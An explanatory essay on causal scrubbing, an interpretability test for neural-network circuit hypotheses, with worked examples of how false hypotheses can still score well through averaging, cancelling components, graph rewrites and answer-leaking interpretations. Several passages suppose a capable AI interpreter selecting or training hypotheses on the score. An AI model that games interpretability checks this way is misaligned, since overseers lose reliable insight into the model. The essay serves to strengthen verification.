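# Gaming causal scrubbing: how false or cherry-picked hypotheses pass, and whether the remedies work

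## What causal scrubbing tests and who makes each choice

Causal scrubbing is a method for testing explanations of how a neural network works. Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues introduced it in December 2022 in *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The method takes an explanation in the form of a diagram, swaps the network's internal values that should be interchangeable if the diagram is right, and measures how much worse the network then performs. If the explanation is correct, performance should hardly change.

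A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers are its activations. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, the main components are attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another, and multilayer perceptrons, which transform the information at a single position. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm these components run. They typically produce a circuit claim, which is a claim that a few specific components produce a behavior, with an account of what each one contributes. A well-known example concerns induction, the tendency of language models to continue "A B … A" with "B". In the simple account, one head marks each word with the word before it, and a head in a later layer finds the word marked with "A", which is "B", and copies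 it.

Before causal scrubbing, researchers mostly judged such explanations case by case. Some changed the activations where they thought a model stored a fact and checked whether its answers changed to match. Others, who proposed that induction heads are the source of a model's ability to learn from its prompt, offered six lines of evidence. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the same work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues objected that judging any one such result took a deep understanding of both the explanation and the behaviour, and a good deal of personal judgement. They wanted something closer to the automatic tests that programmers run on software. The usual tool, ablation, means disabling a component to see whether performance suffers. It suits claims about which components matter but is much less useful for claims about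 what information a component carries, and most of the interesting explanations involve claims of the second kind.

### The three parts of a hypothesis

The interpreter proposes an explanation, and the checker runs the test and decides whether to accept the result. Either may be a person or an AI system. The interpreter gives the checker a hypothesis with three parts, (G, I, c).

- G is a computational graph of the network: nodes for pieces of computation, edges for the values that pass between them. It must be extensionally equal to the original, meaning that it gives the same output on every input in the stated domain, whatever its inner workings. G usually takes in the correct labels and the loss function as well, so its final output is the network's loss (an error score, lower being better) and not just its answer.
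- I is the interpretation, a simpler graph whose nodes compute things like "is the first number above 3?"
- c is the correspondence, which pairs each node of I with the node of G that supposedly represents it. No two nodes of I may share a node of G, and wherever I has an edge, G must have one too.

Under the hypothesis, any part of G without a counterpart in I is unimportant for the behaviour. The correspondence is only a pairing, with no rule for translating "yes" in the interpretation into a particular activation in the network.

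Redwood Research explained causal scrubbing with a toy example. The input is three numbers, z1, z2 and z3, with a label that is True or False. Parts A, B and C of the network process the numbers, and D combines their outputs into an answer. Under the hypothesis, A represents whether z1 is above 3, B represents whether z2 is above 3, and D represents whether at least one of them is. The hypothesis also treats C, z3, and any influence of z2 on A or of z1 on B as irrelevant.

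This hypothesis permits two kinds of swap. An activation that corresponds to a node in the interpretation can be replaced by its value on any other input that gives that node the same value. For example, the first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on the second input can replace its activation on the first. An unimportant activation can be replaced by its value on any input. The unimportant activations are C and the copies of z2 and z3 that feed into A.

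Both are resampling ablations, which replace an activation with one the network produces on another input in the dataset. Earlier work mostly set activations to zero or to their average. The network may never produce either value, so performance could drop just because the value is unusual. Zeroing can also hide a component's importance. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* describes a network with three components trained with dropout, which switches components off at random during training. The network normally relies on M1 and M2, but when M2 outputs zero it falls back on M3 and does almost as well. Zeroing M2 would therefore make it look irrelevant. Giving M2 its value from another input would lower performance, correctly indicating that the network relies on it.

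### From the output back to the input

The algorithm makes every permitted kind of swap at once, working backwards from the output. If the reference input is (5, 6, 7, True), the algorithm keeps the label True, because the final answer is judged against it, and replaces everything else.

1. For D, draw an input that agrees with the reference on "is either of the first two numbers above 3?" The answer is yes, so (8, 0, 4) will do. It now becomes the reference for everything that feeds D.
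2. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on "is z1 above 3?", say (6, 1, 2).
3. For B, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on "is z2 above 3?" The answer there is no, so (2, 3, 5) qualifies. The original reference did have a second number above 3. That fact has now gone, legitimately, since under the hypothesis D needs only one of the two.
4. For C, draw anything: (1, 2, 9).
5. Go up one more level. A must receive z1 = 6, but its z2 and z3 can come from a random input such as (9, 4, 0), so A runs on (6, 4, 0). B must receive z2 = 3 and takes the rest from another random input, (7, 7, 1), so B runs on (7, 3, 1).

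D then combines A's activation on (6, 4, 0), B's on (7, 3, 1) and C's on (1, 2, 9). If the hypothesis is right, D still outputs True. The checker repeats this for many reference inputs, and the average loss is the scrubbed loss.

Because A, B and C now run on different inputs, we can picture the network as a tree in which every path to the output has its own copy of the input. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* proves that the procedure draws inputs across the tree from the most random (maximum-entropy) distribution that still gives each node of the interpretation the same joint distribution of incoming values as ordinary data would. So scrubbing destroys every correlation that the hypothesis does not require it to keep.

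Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later regretted presenting this as a test of hypotheses. In a comment on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a March 2023 post by Scheurer and colleagues, he preferred to think of the algorithm as working out one very aggressive prediction of the hypothesis, namely that all these swaps together leave the average output unchanged. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis has a problem. This framing is more careful about what it means when the prediction holds, since a false hypothesis can make a true prediction.

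### Loss recovered, and why vague hypotheses score well

A raw loss means little on its own, so Redwood Research placed the scrubbed loss on a scale between two reference points. One is the loss of the intact network. The other is the loss after shuffling, which breaks the link between the network's outputs and the correct labels. The formula is

loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − shuffled loss) / (intact loss − shuffled loss) × 100%.

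The result is 100% if scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if the scrubbed network does no better than one with shuffled labels. Values below 0% and above 100% are possible. The appendix calls the figure "not very meaningful as a fraction" and treats it as an aid for comparing losses.

The toy case shows how a wrong hypothesis gets a lower score. Suppose the three numbers are digits from 0 to 9, all equally likely, and A actually responds to whether z1 is above 5. The label is True if z1 is above 5 or z2 is above 3, so the intact network is always right. The hypothesis that A responds to whether z1 is above 3 is now slightly false. Let the loss be the share of wrong answers. Scrubbing will sometimes replace a 7 with a 4 in A's input, and the scrubbed network is wrong on about 14.5% of inputs. With shuffled labels, it would be wrong on about 36.5%. Loss recovered is therefore (14.5 −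 36.5) / (0 − 36.5), or about 60%, compared with 100% for the correct hypothesis.

A hypothesis under which everything matters would also score 100%, because it permits no swaps and so scrubbing changes nothing, yet it explains nothing. It differs from a real explanation in specificity, which is how much a hypothesis claims and therefore how many swaps could refute it.

Redwood Research found the same trade-off in a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The team already had an informal account of how the network did this, and tested it in pieces. They first claimed that three attention heads pass the important information directly to the output, two for one check on the string and the third for another. This recovered 93%. Adding the claim that the first two heads get their information only from the first parenthesis position lowered the score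 to 88%. Adding instead the claim that the third head draws on whether the nesting depth goes negative at each position gave 84%. All the claims together recovered 72%.

The 72% hypothesis contains everything in the 93% one. It scores lower because each added claim permits more swaps, often stacked several layers deep, and each swap can expose an inaccuracy. The authors concluded that their account was subtly wrong in several ways, either because it missed pathways or misdescribed the features that the network uses. A checker who preferred the higher score would have picked the hypothesis with the fewest claims about how the network works. Two hypotheses with the same score may not be equally good either.

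### What the swaps actually depend on

The algorithm uses the interpretation only to decide which inputs to group together at each node. It never compares the interpretation's output with the network's output.

In the toy case, we could change A's question from "is z1 above 3?" to "is z1 at most 3?", do the same for B, and change D's question to "are both at most 3?" The inputs would still fall into the same groups, so the permitted swaps and the score would stay the same. But the interpretation would now give the opposite answer on every input, and anyone who used it to predict the network would be wrong every time.

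A hypothesis intuitively claims that an activation represents a certain feature, but Chan and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm tests a weaker claim about groups of inputs that agree on the feature. They thought this was enough to meaningfully test the hypotheses they cared about, though "not strong enough to eliminate all incorrect hypotheses". A pass is therefore evidence that the interpretation groups inputs in a way that preserves average performance on that dataset. Even this evidence is imperfect, because swaps that help on some inputs can offset swaps that hurt on others (cancellation).

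### The choices behind a score

Causal scrubbing requires at least seven choices before it produces a percentage. In Redwood Research's experiments, the same team made all of them, which is normal for exploratory research. When the interpreter and the checker are different parties, it matters a lot who makes each choice. If the interpreter submits a finished experiment, the choices are divided roughly as follows.

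| Choice | In the toy case | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and metric | Average loss on the True/False label | The interpreter, in saying what the explanation is about |
| Dataset | The inputs from which every swap comes | Usually the interpreter, together with the behaviour |
| Rewriting of the network graph | Treating the network as pieces A, B, C and D | The interpreter, provided outputs stay the same |
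| Interpretation | "Above 3", "at least one" | The interpreter |
| Correspondence | Which piece goes with which question | The interpreter |
| Which unimportant parts to sample together | One random input for everything unimportant that feeds a given piece | The algorithm by default, though the interpreter can change it |
| Pass mark | None | The checker, if anyone |

Causal scrubbing lets the interpreter replace the network graph G with any graph that gives the same outputs. This is useful when one head serves two purposes, because the interpreter can duplicate its node. It also helps when the feature of interest occupies only some directions within an activation, because the interpreter can split the activation into a part that matters and a remainder that supposedly does not. But the same rule permits a lookup table in place of the whole computation, as the appendix to *Causal Scrubbing*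 acknowledges. Chan and colleagues wrote that allowing rewrites seems innocuous but is "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach".

Causal scrubbing also involves a choice about how to sample unimportant activations. Suppose that unimportant activations R and S feed one important node, and X and Y feed another. The checker could take all four from one random input, or take each from its own. By default, the algorithm uses one input for R and S and another for X and Y. Independent draws permit more swaps and so make the hypothesis more specific, whereas joint draws preserve correlations that aren't part of the hypothesis. The algorithm's designers decided against sampling every unimportant node separately, partly because what counts as separate depends on how the graph is divided into nodes.

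Causal scrubbing does not set a passing score, so a checker who wants a yes or no has to choose one with little guidance from its authors. Some months after publication, Shlegeris commented on the original post that he had been wrong to think he understood the scores: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He wrote that he would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct at a score like 95%, but his results were well below that.

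### Honest mistakes and hypotheses selected for passing

Causal scrubbing may still be useful to a researcher who wants to find her own errors, and the evidence for this use is fairly encouraging. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* reports a trial on an artificial network that adds four digits in a known order. The trial scrubbed 24 hypotheses, one for each possible order. Swapping the two digits in the first addition, which makes no real difference, did not raise the loss. Other rearrangements did, and the loss rose more when a hypothesis got more of the computation wrong.

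However, those 24 hypotheses were not chosen for their scores. An honest mistake comes from misunderstanding the network, so there is no particular reason for it to be one the test can't detect. A pass is weaker evidence when somebody picks hypotheses for their scores. Suppose one false hypothesis in a thousand passes by luck. If an interpreter submits a single sincere attempt, a pass is strong evidence. But the chance that at least one of 5,000 independent false hypotheses passes is over 99%, and the checker would see the same score as for a sincere attempt.

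This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Redwood Research recommended causal scrubbing for the "inner loop" of research, where an interpreter revises a hypothesis and checks the score, and the team improved its own account of induction that way. This is a sensible way to work, but it also selects hypotheses by their score. A capable AI system could run the same loop over far more hypotheses than any checker could read, or train directly on loss recovered as its reward. Its hypotheses might also be too complicated for a person to judge by eye. The team expected that explanations of large networks could be that complicated, and placed much of its hope in applications where machines, not people, use the explanations. If no person can judge whether a hypothesis is plausible, the decision to accept it depends entirely on the test.

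A check that could be relied on in this way would provide trust-free verification, meaning that a pass is good evidence whoever proposed the hypothesis and however they found it. Factoring is a simple example. If someone claims that 8,633 is 89 times 97, a checker can confirm it by multiplying, whether the factors came from an adversary or from a blind search through millions of pairs. Proof checkers such as Lean do the same for mathematical proofs. *Causal Scrubbing* considers this comparison in its appendix and rejects it. The paper speculates that no efficient algorithm can reject every false explanation of a network, and it sketches a weaker kind of checking in which an adversary adds detail to the hypothesis. The researchers ultimately hoped for an interpretability process in which one could use powerful optimisation "and still trust the conclusions", but they did not think they had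 one.

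## Setting the metric and the pass mark

The network's average loss can be the same before and after scrubbing even if the swaps change the loss on every input. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives two small examples that are easy to check by hand.

### Two false hypotheses with the right average

The inputs in the first example are the four pairs of bits 00, 01, 10 and 11, all equally common. The correct label is the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The network is bad at this task and returns the first bit. The hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. This is false because the bits differ on half the inputs.

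Under the hypothesis, only the second bit matters, so scrubbing keeps it and takes the first bit from another input. The scrubbed network therefore returns a random bit, which is wrong half the time regardless of the label. The loss is the absolute difference between the network's output and the label.

| Input | Label | Network's answer | Loss before | Average loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
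| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing changed the loss by 0.5 on each of the four inputs, raising it on two and lowering it on two, so the average did not change. The post counts this as 100% of the loss recovered, but the score is strictly undefined. Shuffling the labels also gives a loss of 0.5, so the formula divides zero by zero. A checker can rule out such cases by refusing to score any network that does no better than its own shuffled baseline, because such a network has no performance to explain.

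That rule doesn't help with the second example. The input is a list of numbers: three digits from 0 to 9, then a last number that is either −1 or 1 with equal probability. The label is the sum of the whole list. The network adds everything up correctly but then adds another 2, so its loss is always 2. The hypothesis is that it sums only the first three numbers and that the last one is irrelevant. Scrubbing therefore replaces the last number with one from another input, with three possible results:

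- Half the time, the new number is the same as the old one and the error is still 2.
- A quarter of the time, −1 replaces 1. This lowers the answer by 2, which happens to correct the network's mistake, and the error is 0.
- A quarter of the time, 1 replaces −1. The answer is now 4 too high.

The average is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 = 2, the same as before. Shuffled labels give a loss of 6.0, so loss recovered is (2 − 6) / (2 − 6), or 100%, even though the network does much better than its baseline and the hypothesis is wrong about which numbers the network uses.

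### Why the network has to make mistakes

Errors can cancel only if some swaps lower the loss, which is impossible when the loss is already zero on every input. If the network in the second example computed the sum correctly, without the extra 2, its loss would be 0. Replacing the last number would then leave the answer right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so the scrubbed loss would be 1.0 and loss recovered would fall to about 83%.

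This also limits how much harm cancellation can hide. Since this kind of loss can't go below zero, swaps can't reduce the average by more than the intact network's loss. If the average hasn't changed, the harm from the bad swaps equals the benefit from the good ones, so it can't exceed the intact loss. The parenthesis classifier that Redwood Research studied had a loss of 0.0003, so cancellation could hide almost no harm. It could hide much more in a language model that predicts ordinary text, where the loss is higher because nobody can predict the next word with certainty.

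The limit depends on the metric, however, and many circuit studies don't use a loss with a floor at zero. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition to locate circuits in language models, bases its metric on the logit difference, the gap between the network's scores for two candidate answers. High accuracy doesn't prevent changes in this gap from canceling, because a network that is right every time can still become more confident on some prompts and less confident on others. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as one average divided by another, which allows the same cancellation.

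### Averaging before or after taking the difference

A commenter on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* suggested comparing the losses on each input before averaging. Another suggested ignoring the labels and comparing the scrubbed network's outputs with the original network's. The three measures give the following results on the sum example.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
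| Difference between average losses | 2 − 2 | 0 |
| Average absolute change in loss per input | ½ × 0 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 | 1.0 |
| Average distance between original and scrubbed outputs | ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 | 1.0 |

Either of the last two exposes the problem. A third commenter proposed a signed-rank test, which checks whether changes tend to fall on one side of zero. It wouldn't help here, because the loss falls by 2 as often as it rises by 2.

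*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), which tests claims about the routes that information takes through a network, uses the per-input measure. Its "unexplained effect" is the absolute difference in loss after an intervention, averaged over inputs. For a single input, the paper drops the absolute value to show whether the intervention helped or hurt. The sign would also be useful in the sum example, where the inputs that improved all end in 1 and the ones that got worse all end in −1, which makes it easy to see what the hypothesis left out.

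The two remedies agree on the sum example but can disagree elsewhere, because a network can change its answer without changing its loss. A commenter on Redwood Research's appendix imagined a network that has learned sin(x), tested on data whose labels are all 0. If scrubbing turned its output into cos(x), the average squared error would be 0.5 before and after. The absolute change in loss per input would average about 0.64, and the squared distance between the outputs would average 1.0, so both measures would catch the problem overall. But at 135 degrees the output would go from 0.71 to −0.71 with no change in squared error, so the per-input loss would miss the change there.

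The authors replied that the metric is part of what one chooses to explain. With these labels and this loss, one is explaining why the network does as badly as it does, and cos(x) does just as badly. This is logically fine, but it doesn't much help a checker who wanted to know what the network computes.

Other researchers compare outputs directly. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, measure performance as the loss against the full network's own predictions, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A commenter on the *Pitfalls* post proposed KL divergence, but the post's writers thought that errors might still cancel because it too gets averaged. The commenter had the stronger argument. KL divergence is never negative, so its average can be zero only if it is zero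 on every input that the checker ran. The average can still be small when differences are rare.

### Is the leftover difference just noise?

Shlegeris objected to output distances in the same discussion. Sometimes we want to explain an average, such as why a network does well on its validation set, and we hope the explanation will help predict how it does on new data. A network may also contain random interference, for instance when a single neuron carries two unrelated features and each slightly disturbs the other. An explanation that leaves out this interference will get individual outputs wrong, and so will score badly on an output distance, even if it is right about the mechanism behind the network's performance. Redwood Research had made a similar point in the appendix, that matching every output would require explaining the behaviour of a freshly initialised network that isn't doing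 anything interesting.

A variant of the sum example shows that this is a real drawback. Suppose a network adds up some digits and adds 2 by mistake, and interference moves its answer up or down by 1 at random. Its loss is 3 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half, which averages 2. The hypothesis that it sums the digits and adds 2, and that the interference is unimportant, seems like a good explanation. Scrubbing gives each input the interference from another one. The average loss is still 2, so the hypothesis scores 100%, as it should. But half the outputs now differ from the original by 2, so the average output distance is 1.0, and so is the average size of the change in loss per input.

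Those are exactly the figures for the false hypothesis about the last number, so the per-input measures count against a reasonable hypothesis as much as against the false one.

The commenter who had proposed output distances didn't accept that this was a flaw. If an interpreter says that part of a network computes f, and it actually computes f plus a bit of g, the hypothesis is wrong and the metric should show it. Otherwise interpreters could make up hypotheses and hide their failings as "small random fluctuations". The commenter added that something with no net effect on one set of inputs may matter a great deal on another. For example, a heuristic that does little for the inputs under test may be crucial elsewhere, and a leftover memorised circuit that is harmless now may ruin performance on new data.

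This reply is strong because Shlegeris wanted the explanation in order to predict performance on new data. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* illustrates the disagreement with prompts that compare the sizes of animals. A network may lean towards the more common word. If every prompt with "bigger" has a twin with "smaller", this tendency helps on one and hurts on the other. The paper notes that taking the difference after averaging would make such tendencies count as unimportant, but that they could be useful on a wider range of inputs.

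New inputs can sometimes distinguish the false hypothesis from the good explanation. If the last number in the original sum example is −5 or 5, the intact network's loss is still 2, but the scrubbed loss is now 6 (half the errors are 2, a quarter are 8 and a quarter are 12), so the false hypothesis fails. If the interference in the variant grows to 5 in either direction, the average loss is 5 both before and after scrubbing, so the good explanation still passes. The label "noise" is thus a further claim about the network, and a checker can ask for evidence of it. If the checker can't rely on the interpreter, it seems better to begin with an output distance and require the interpreter to explain any remaining difference. This will reject some true explanations, but that is usually less harmful than accepting false ones.

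One compromise is to compare the network's choices and ignore small changes in its confidence. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) checks how often a circuit picks the same answer as the full model from a fixed set of candidates, with separate figures for the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Interference too weak to change the answer does not lower this score. The separate figures matter because a model that is right 95% of the time will agree with a perfect answer key on 95% of prompts, although the key reproduces none of its errors. In the XOR example, agreement would be 50% on both groups. In the sum example, if we count exact matches, the network is always wrong and the scrubbed version repeats its answer only half the time. So this measure would catch both false hypotheses, but it would miss a change in confidence that falls just short of changing the answer.

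### What a percentage means

Even without cancellation, a false hypothesis can score well enough to pass. When the network in the sum example adds correctly, ignoring the last number scores about 83%. If the list had ten digits before the last number instead of three, the same mistake would still produce a loss of 1.0, but the score would be about 90%. Longer lists have more variable sums, so shuffling the labels increases the loss more and the mistake looks smaller by comparison.

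A pass mark of 85% would reject the first of these and accept the second. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a study of refusal and sycophancy in language models, uses this threshold. It calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the performance difference between a normal and a corrupted run. Its baseline differs from the one causal scrubbing uses, so the percentages aren't comparable. This is one reason it's difficult to borrow a pass mark from another experiment.

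The shuffled baseline is also unusually easy to beat. Redwood Research acknowledged that it is worse than a calibrated guess made with no information about the input. In the parenthesis experiments, 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57. The network with shuffled labels had a loss of 4.30, because it was very confident and the loss function penalises confident mistakes heavily. On the resulting scale, the constant guess would score 87%, compared with 72% for the team's full hypothesis. The hypothesis still has some value. The scrubbed network is still very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss, and a simple recalibration would probably put it ahead of the constant guess. But a score of 72% doesn't mean that the hypothesis explains 72% of the network's behaviour.

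A completely correct hypothesis should score 100%, apart from sampling noise, because swaps require exact agreement on a feature. A lower score shows that the hypothesis is wrong somewhere. Redwood Research accepted imperfect scores anyway and described this as an inconsistency in the approach. Setting a pass mark of 95% therefore means deciding how wrong a hypothesis may be, and the score doesn't show where the error is. In the toy case with three digits, where shuffled labels gave an error rate of 36.5%, a 95% score allows the scrubbed network to be wrong on about 1.8% of inputs. An interpreter could leave out a mechanism that decides the answer on one input in a hundred and still pass.

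A higher score also doesn't always indicate a better explanation. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) distinguishes two common summaries of circuit performance. The circuit performance ratio rises as a circuit does better, even if it outperforms the intact model. The circuit-model distance penalizes deviations from the intact model in either direction. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* recommends the ratio for finding components that help with a task, and the distance for explaining the whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. The distance is clearly the better choice for checking explanations. But both summaries use average performance, so neither would detect deviations that cancel out between inputs.

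Two 2026 papers raise further doubts about ranking by score. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* lets a circuit pass if accuracy drops by no more than a small tolerance, and points out that two circuits with little overlap can both pass. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* compares circuits of equal size and finds that a circuit with a higher faithfulness score can behave worse on held-out prompts. Its explanation is that replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so a high score shows a good match only under those altered conditions.

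Statistical tests might supply a less arbitrary threshold. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* breaks the idea of a circuit into several formal hypotheses, each with its own test. This makes the standard explicit, and it revealed that two published circuits could lose 20% of their edges with little effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit outperforms all 100. This is worth checking, but it is an easy test to pass. Most random sets of edges probably can't do the task at all, so almost any circuit found by a competent search should outperform them.

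In the comment on Redwood Research's original post where he admitted his confusion about the scores, Shlegeris proposed using the scrubbing score to search for explanations and then judging them by what people can do with them. For example, people might use an explanation to construct inputs that fool the network, or to tell apart two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. He compared this to language models, which developers train to predict text but evaluate largely on whether they can do useful things. In a later review, he recommended that researchers measure performance on practical tasks instead of faithfulness, because he doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of realistic networks.

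The sum example shows why this is attractive. Anyone who believed the last number was irrelevant would predict that changing it from −1 to 1 wouldn't change the answer, and one trial would prove them wrong. But a capable interpreter may be able to do the practical task without the explanation. It could find inputs that fool the network by brute search, then attach any explanation it liked. A fairer test would give the explanation to someone else and check whether they do better with it than without it. Even then, success would only show that the explanation is good enough for that use.

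### What to settle before seeing the hypothesis

If the interpreter picks the metric after running the test, the sum example can be a perfect pass or a clear failure, depending on whether the difference comes before or after the average. The checker should therefore write down the following in advance:

- **The question.** An explanation of why the network performs well calls for a loss. An explanation of what it computes calls for a comparison with the network's own outputs.
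- **The order of operations.** The default should be to take the difference on each input and only then average, and to keep the individual results.
- **The reference points.** These should include the best constant guess as well as the shuffled baseline, with all losses in their original units beside any percentage.
- **The pass mark.** It should limit deviations in both directions, so that 115% is no better than 85%, and it should come from the harm that an error of that size would do in the intended use.
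- **The breakdown.** The checker should name the groups of inputs that must pass separately, including the ones that the network gets wrong.

One or two metrics that the interpreter didn't know about are also worth computing. As someone replying to Redwood Research's appendix put it, a circuit that looks good on one metric and bad on all the others has probably overfitted to that one.

If the checker fixes the metric, the interpreter can't choose a favourable one but can still search for false hypotheses that do well on it. Every measure here also depends only on the network's output. If one component raises an output and another lowers it by the same amount, an explanation that omits both can match the original on every input, giving an output distance of exactly zero.

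## Checking for harmful effects left out of the hypothesis

Redwood Research gave a simple example of omitted components that cancel each other, in reply to the commenter who wanted to compare outputs instead of losses. Suppose a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). Two components produce the behaviour and the third inhibits it. An interpreter who finds one of the first two can present it as the whole explanation. That component's output will equal the network's exactly, because the other two cancel.

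The explanation is good enough for predicting what the network outputs on this data, but it is wrong about how the network produces that output. Someone who relied on it would expect switching off the third component to change nothing, when it would double the output.

Whether causal scrubbing catches this depends on how it samples inputs for the two omitted components. By default, both get the same random input, x′, so their contributions, sin(x′) and −sin(x′), cancel and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. If they get separate inputs, x′ and x″, their contributions sum to sin(x′) − sin(x″), which is generally not zero. With x spread evenly over a full cycle, the mean squared difference from the original output is then 1.0, twice the mean square of the output itself. Resampling only one of the two components also gives 1.0.

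Leaving out something harmful makes the scrubbed network look better than it should, which can offset the damage from leaving out something helpful. In the sin example the two effects are equal on every input. They usually won't be, but they only have to match on average for a hypothesis to pass on average loss. This involves two mistakes that offset each other, unlike cancellation across inputs, where a single mistake helps on some inputs and hurts on others.

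### A hypothesis that supplies the answers

The surplus doesn't have to come from a component of the network. In an example from Redwood Research's appendix, each input is a number and a mode, either EASY or HARD, and the two modes are equally common. The task is to guess the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the network cannot compute.

| Mode | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
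|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

This network does best by guessing in EASY mode, which earns ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5 points on average. In HARD mode a guess would lose 5 points on average, so the network answers "I don't know" and gets 0. Its overall average is 0.25 points.

One false hypothesis is that the network outputs its guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode. Its graph has only one node after the input, so scrubbing replaces the whole input with another for which the interpretation gives the same answer. Half the replacements are EASY and half are HARD.

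- For a HARD input whose correct answer is 1, a HARD replacement produces "I don't know" and scores 0. An EASY replacement is one on which the network guesses 1, which happens to be correct here and scores 10. The average is 5.
- For an EASY input on which the network guesses 1, an EASY replacement produces the same guess, worth 0.5 on average, and a HARD replacement scores 0. The average is 0.25.

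The scrubbed network therefore averages (5 + 0.25) / 2 = 2.625 points, more than ten times the intact network's score. It still can't compute the hash, but the interpretation contains the correct answers, which reach the output through the choice of replacement inputs.

A score this high would make most checkers suspicious. If shuffling pairs each output with the mode and answer of another input, the baseline is −1.125 points, and the hypothesis recovers about 273% of the performance. But an interpreter can offset the surplus with a loss elsewhere. Suppose the network also plays a second game, in which a real skill earns it 2.375 points on average, and the hypothesis treats that skill as irrelevant. If scrubbing reduces the second score to zero, the intact network's total is 0.25 + 2.375 = 2.625 and the scrubbed network's total is 2.625 + 0 = 2.625. The totals match, so the hypothesis passes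 even though it is wrong about both games.

Scoring the two games separately would expose this. Comparing outputs would too, because the scrubbed network gives a different answer on half of the inputs in the first game. The checker could also compare the interpretation's own answers with the network's, which causal scrubbing doesn't do. The two sets of answers disagree on every HARD input. An adversary who insisted that swaps preserve the mode would bring the first game's score back down to 0.25.

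### Interference that shrinks under separate sampling

Redwood Research also pointed out that scrubbing can reduce noise. If two parts of a noise term rise and fall together, drawing them from separate inputs makes their sum vary less. The network then seems less affected by noise than it really is, which can hide the omission of something useful from the hypothesis.

Suppose a network should output s + t but outputs s + t + e₁ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are copies of the same random interference. Let s, t and the interference be independent with mean zero, and let s have variance v and each copy of the interference have variance σ². The intact network's error is 2e₁, so its mean squared error is 4σ².

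Drawing e₁ and e₂ from separate inputs reduces the original 4σ² to σ² + σ² = 2σ². Suppose the hypothesis also falsely treats s as unimportant. Scrubbing then replaces s with a value s′ from another input, and the difference s′ − s adds 2v. The total is 2v + 2σ², which equals the original 4σ² when v = σ².

If all the variances are 1, including that of t, the intact loss is 4 and shuffled labels give a loss of 8. The four possible combinations then score as follows.

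| | e₁ and e₂ from one input | e₁ and e₂ from separate inputs |
|---|---|---|
| s important | Loss 4, 100% recovered | Loss 2, 150% recovered |
| s unimportant | Loss 6, 50% recovered | Loss 4, 100% recovered |

The top left entry is a good explanation with the interference left as noise, and the bottom right entry is wrong about s. Comparing outputs doesn't separate them either, because the mean squared distance from the original outputs is 8 for both. Changing the sampling or scoring each claim by itself does separate them. A checker who tests only the combined hypothesis gets 100%. Testing it with s restored gives 150%, and drawing the interference from a single input gives 50%.

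The default sampling rule gives some protection, but an interpreter can get around it. If s, e₁ and e₂ all feed the final sum, the algorithm draws them from one random input, and the false hypothesis scores 50%. The interpreter can rewrite the graph so that one node adds e₁ to t and the next adds e₂ and s to the result. The new graph computes the same answer on every input, so the rules allow it. But e₁ and e₂ now feed different nodes, so the algorithm draws them separately and the score rises to 100%.

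Redwood Research reported a real instance of this in an experiment on its parenthesis classifier. The intact network's loss was almost zero, so separate sampling could hardly have pushed the score above 100%. It could still have raised a score from, say, 70% to 80%, and the result wouldn't have looked odd. A score below 100% is therefore poor evidence that there is no surplus, even though a score above 100% is good evidence of one.

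The problem doesn't show up under joint sampling in the sin example or under separate sampling here, so the checker should try both. A large difference between the two results means the hypothesis has left out a correlation that affects performance. It doesn't prove bad faith, since the good explanation of this network also moves from 100% to 150%. The interpreter should then add the correlation to the hypothesis and rerun the test.

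### Inhibitory heads in GPT-2

Trained networks contain components that push against the right answer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Three of these, the name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. Two others, the negative name movers, attend to the same name and lower its score. The researchers speculated that the negative heads help the model hedge, because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

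Redwood Research cited these heads as an example of how a false hypothesis can pass. A model may use a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply, along with other components that inhibit the rule. On a dataset where the rule always applies, the inhibition only hurts performance. A hypothesis that leaves out the inhibition will overestimate how much the rule contributes, so the interpreter may not notice that helpful components are missing from it too.

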